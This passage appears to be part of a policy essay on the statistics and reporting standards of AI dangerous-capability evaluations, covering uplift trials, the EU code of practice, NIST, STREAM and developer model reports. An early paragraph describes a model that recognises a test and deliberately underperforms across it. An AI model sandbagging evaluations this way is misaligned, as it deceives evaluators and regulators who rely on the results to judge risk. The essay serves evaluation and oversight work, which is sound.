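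The number of positive controls also matters. A team that succeeds with all ten reference models could still have a true success rate as low as 74%, by the same calculation as the rule of three. The reference models should also include safe ones because, as Kaur showed, a failure means little if the team "succeeds" about as often against safe models as against unsafe ones.

A positive control run on a reference model also can't show that the tested model is performing as well as it can. Kaur points out that if a model recognises a test and adopts a single strategy for all of it, repeated null results are no longer independent. Ten thousand clean answers may then reflect a single strategy of underperforming. Evaluators can reduce this risk by retraining the model on the task or making the test look like ordinary use.

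### What the current standards require

In the EU, developers of general-purpose AI can follow a code of practice to meet their duties under the AI Act. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes the code as voluntary. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), developers may show compliance in other ways, and the European Commission's enforcement powers begin in August 2026, a year after the duties do.

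The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) has strong elicitation requirements. Signatories must use state-of-the-art methods, match what relevant attackers could do, and, where appropriate, give evaluators the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. Evaluators need enough time (the chapter describes at least 20 business days as suitable for most tests) and enough engineering support to find bugs and refusals that artificially lower scores. These provisions address most of the elicitation problems that a margin test can't detect.

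The code is much less specific about statistics. Its appendix on evaluations requires internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, but doesn't set a minimum statistical power or a maximum width for the confidence interval. When signatories decide whether a risk is acceptable, they must include a "safety margin" that accounts for weak elicitation. They choose its size, but it must be "appropriate". A developer could commit to a numerical margin for uplift, or it could meet the wording with a paragraph explaining its judgement.

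One provision closely resembles an equivalence test. A developer can skip some requirements, including outside evaluation, if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The new model's benchmark scores must be no higher than the reference model's "within a negligible margin of error". That phrase could mean that the scores differ by a trivial amount, which can't be established with a noisy benchmark. It could also mean only that the difference is nonsignificant, a result that noise makes easy to get. The code asks for a wider safety margin when measurements are uncertain, which supports the first reading.

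The code also limits how far small increases can add up. A reference model must either have been on the market before the code or have gone through the full assessment, so a developer can't use one exempted model to exempt the next.

In the United States, NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework (2023) recommends reporting measures of uncertainty with test results, but it doesn't specify how much power a test needs or how small an effect must be to count as negligible. A developer can follow it and still publish an underpowered null result with a wide interval.

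*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposed a more detailed reporting standard for chemical and biological benchmarks. To meet it in full, a developer must publish a confidence interval or another measure of uncertainty, the number of runs, and the elicitation methods, including limits on time or tokens. The developer must also state which results would rule a capability in or out, and what evidence would have changed its overall conclusion. It can withhold sensitive details if an independent third party attests to them.

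STREAM assesses how well a developer reports a test, so a weak test can earn full marks if it is reported honestly. Even the confidence interval can be too narrow. In the standard's invented example, a model scores 47.3% over ten runs, with an interval from 42.1% to 52.5% that seems to come from the spread between runs. Repeating the same questions doesn't show how the model would do on different ones, and a developer can shrink this kind of interval by adding runs.

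### Whether developers comply

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) checks three reports from spring 2025 against the STREAM criteria. The reports, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, were chosen because they were among the most detailed. At least one report fully met eight of the 23 criteria, and at least one partly met another eight. None met the remaining seven. No report described its elicitation in full, and none stated specifically what evidence would have reversed its conclusions.

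All three reports came out before the standard, so the comparison doesn't show that anyone broke a rule. Reed and colleagues had also helped write STREAM, but they sent their assessments to the companies and invited objections. They think reporting has become more detailed over time.

One of their examples shows why a report needs these details. OpenAI's report gave o3 and the older o1 the same score of 59% on a virology troubleshooting test that asked for one correct answer per question, which suggests no progress. When the test's designers later used a harder version that required every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Scores on the easier version may have reached a ceiling that hid the improvement.

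On versions of that test, Google DeepMind reported confidence intervals but no human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic reported human scores but no labelled intervals. Reed and colleagues added human scores to Gemini's six results and found that the model beat experts on three and plausibly matched them on the other three. But on the virology test, the experts had taken a harder version than the model had.

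That comparison does not cover uplift trials, which developers often report in less detail. Vaccaro and colleagues list nine published entries for tests with people. Four give no uplift ratio, and the three that give ratios for Anthropic's models give no sample size. Claude Sonnet 4 had a ratio of 1.7, which was not significant. Without a confidence interval or a sample size, nobody outside Anthropic can calculate whether that result rules out the 2.5 found for Opus 4.

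Compliance with the EU code is harder to check because developers send the required model reports to the EU's AI Office. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared what eight companies had disclosed about elicitation with the code's requirements. The disclosures it records include flexible token limits in cyber tests and scores based on five attempts in weapons tests. Some reports therefore mention the right methods, but readers still need to know whether those methods bring out a capability the model has.

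### False alarms, delay and exposure

Reversing the burden of proof means some harmless models will fail. With 80% power, a harmless model fails one trial in five, and it has only a 33% chance of passing on all of five independent tasks. With the 95% power that Vaccaro and colleagues recommend, that chance rises to 77%. A model with a real uplift just below the margin will fail much more often, even though its developer's claim is true.

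The harm from a false alarm depends on what the developer must do after a failed test. Withholding the model may do a lot of harm, including lost benefits for medicine and research, while adding filters for dangerous biology questions does much less. A failed test shows only that nobody has shown the model to be safe enough, not that it is dangerous, so the developer should be able to change the response if better evidence appears later.

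Delay is a serious problem because uplift studies can take months, and developers release new models much more often than that. The laboratory work in the novice trial took eight weeks, about twice the 20 business days the EU code mentions. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest predicting uplift from cheap benchmarks and running human trials only as spot checks or when the prediction exceeds a threshold. Such a prediction would be very uncertain because their table has only nine published ratios, which come from different tasks and mostly have unknown sample sizes. A developer would have to include that uncertainty in the upper bound, so the model would often fail without a new trial.

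Larger trials also expose more people to dangerous knowledge. The 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed had a median of 110 participants. Ruling out a doubling in the novice trial's setting would take about 1,280 participants, even if the models had no effect. Teaching that many people how to plan a biological attack could create more risk than the trial removes. Using harmless stand-ins, screening participants and splitting tasks among different people all reduce the exposure, but each makes the test less like a real attack.

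For the most dangerous tasks, a developer may therefore be unable to run a trial large enough to pass. It can then report that it couldn't rule out an important uplift and apply the safeguards it would use if the capability were present.
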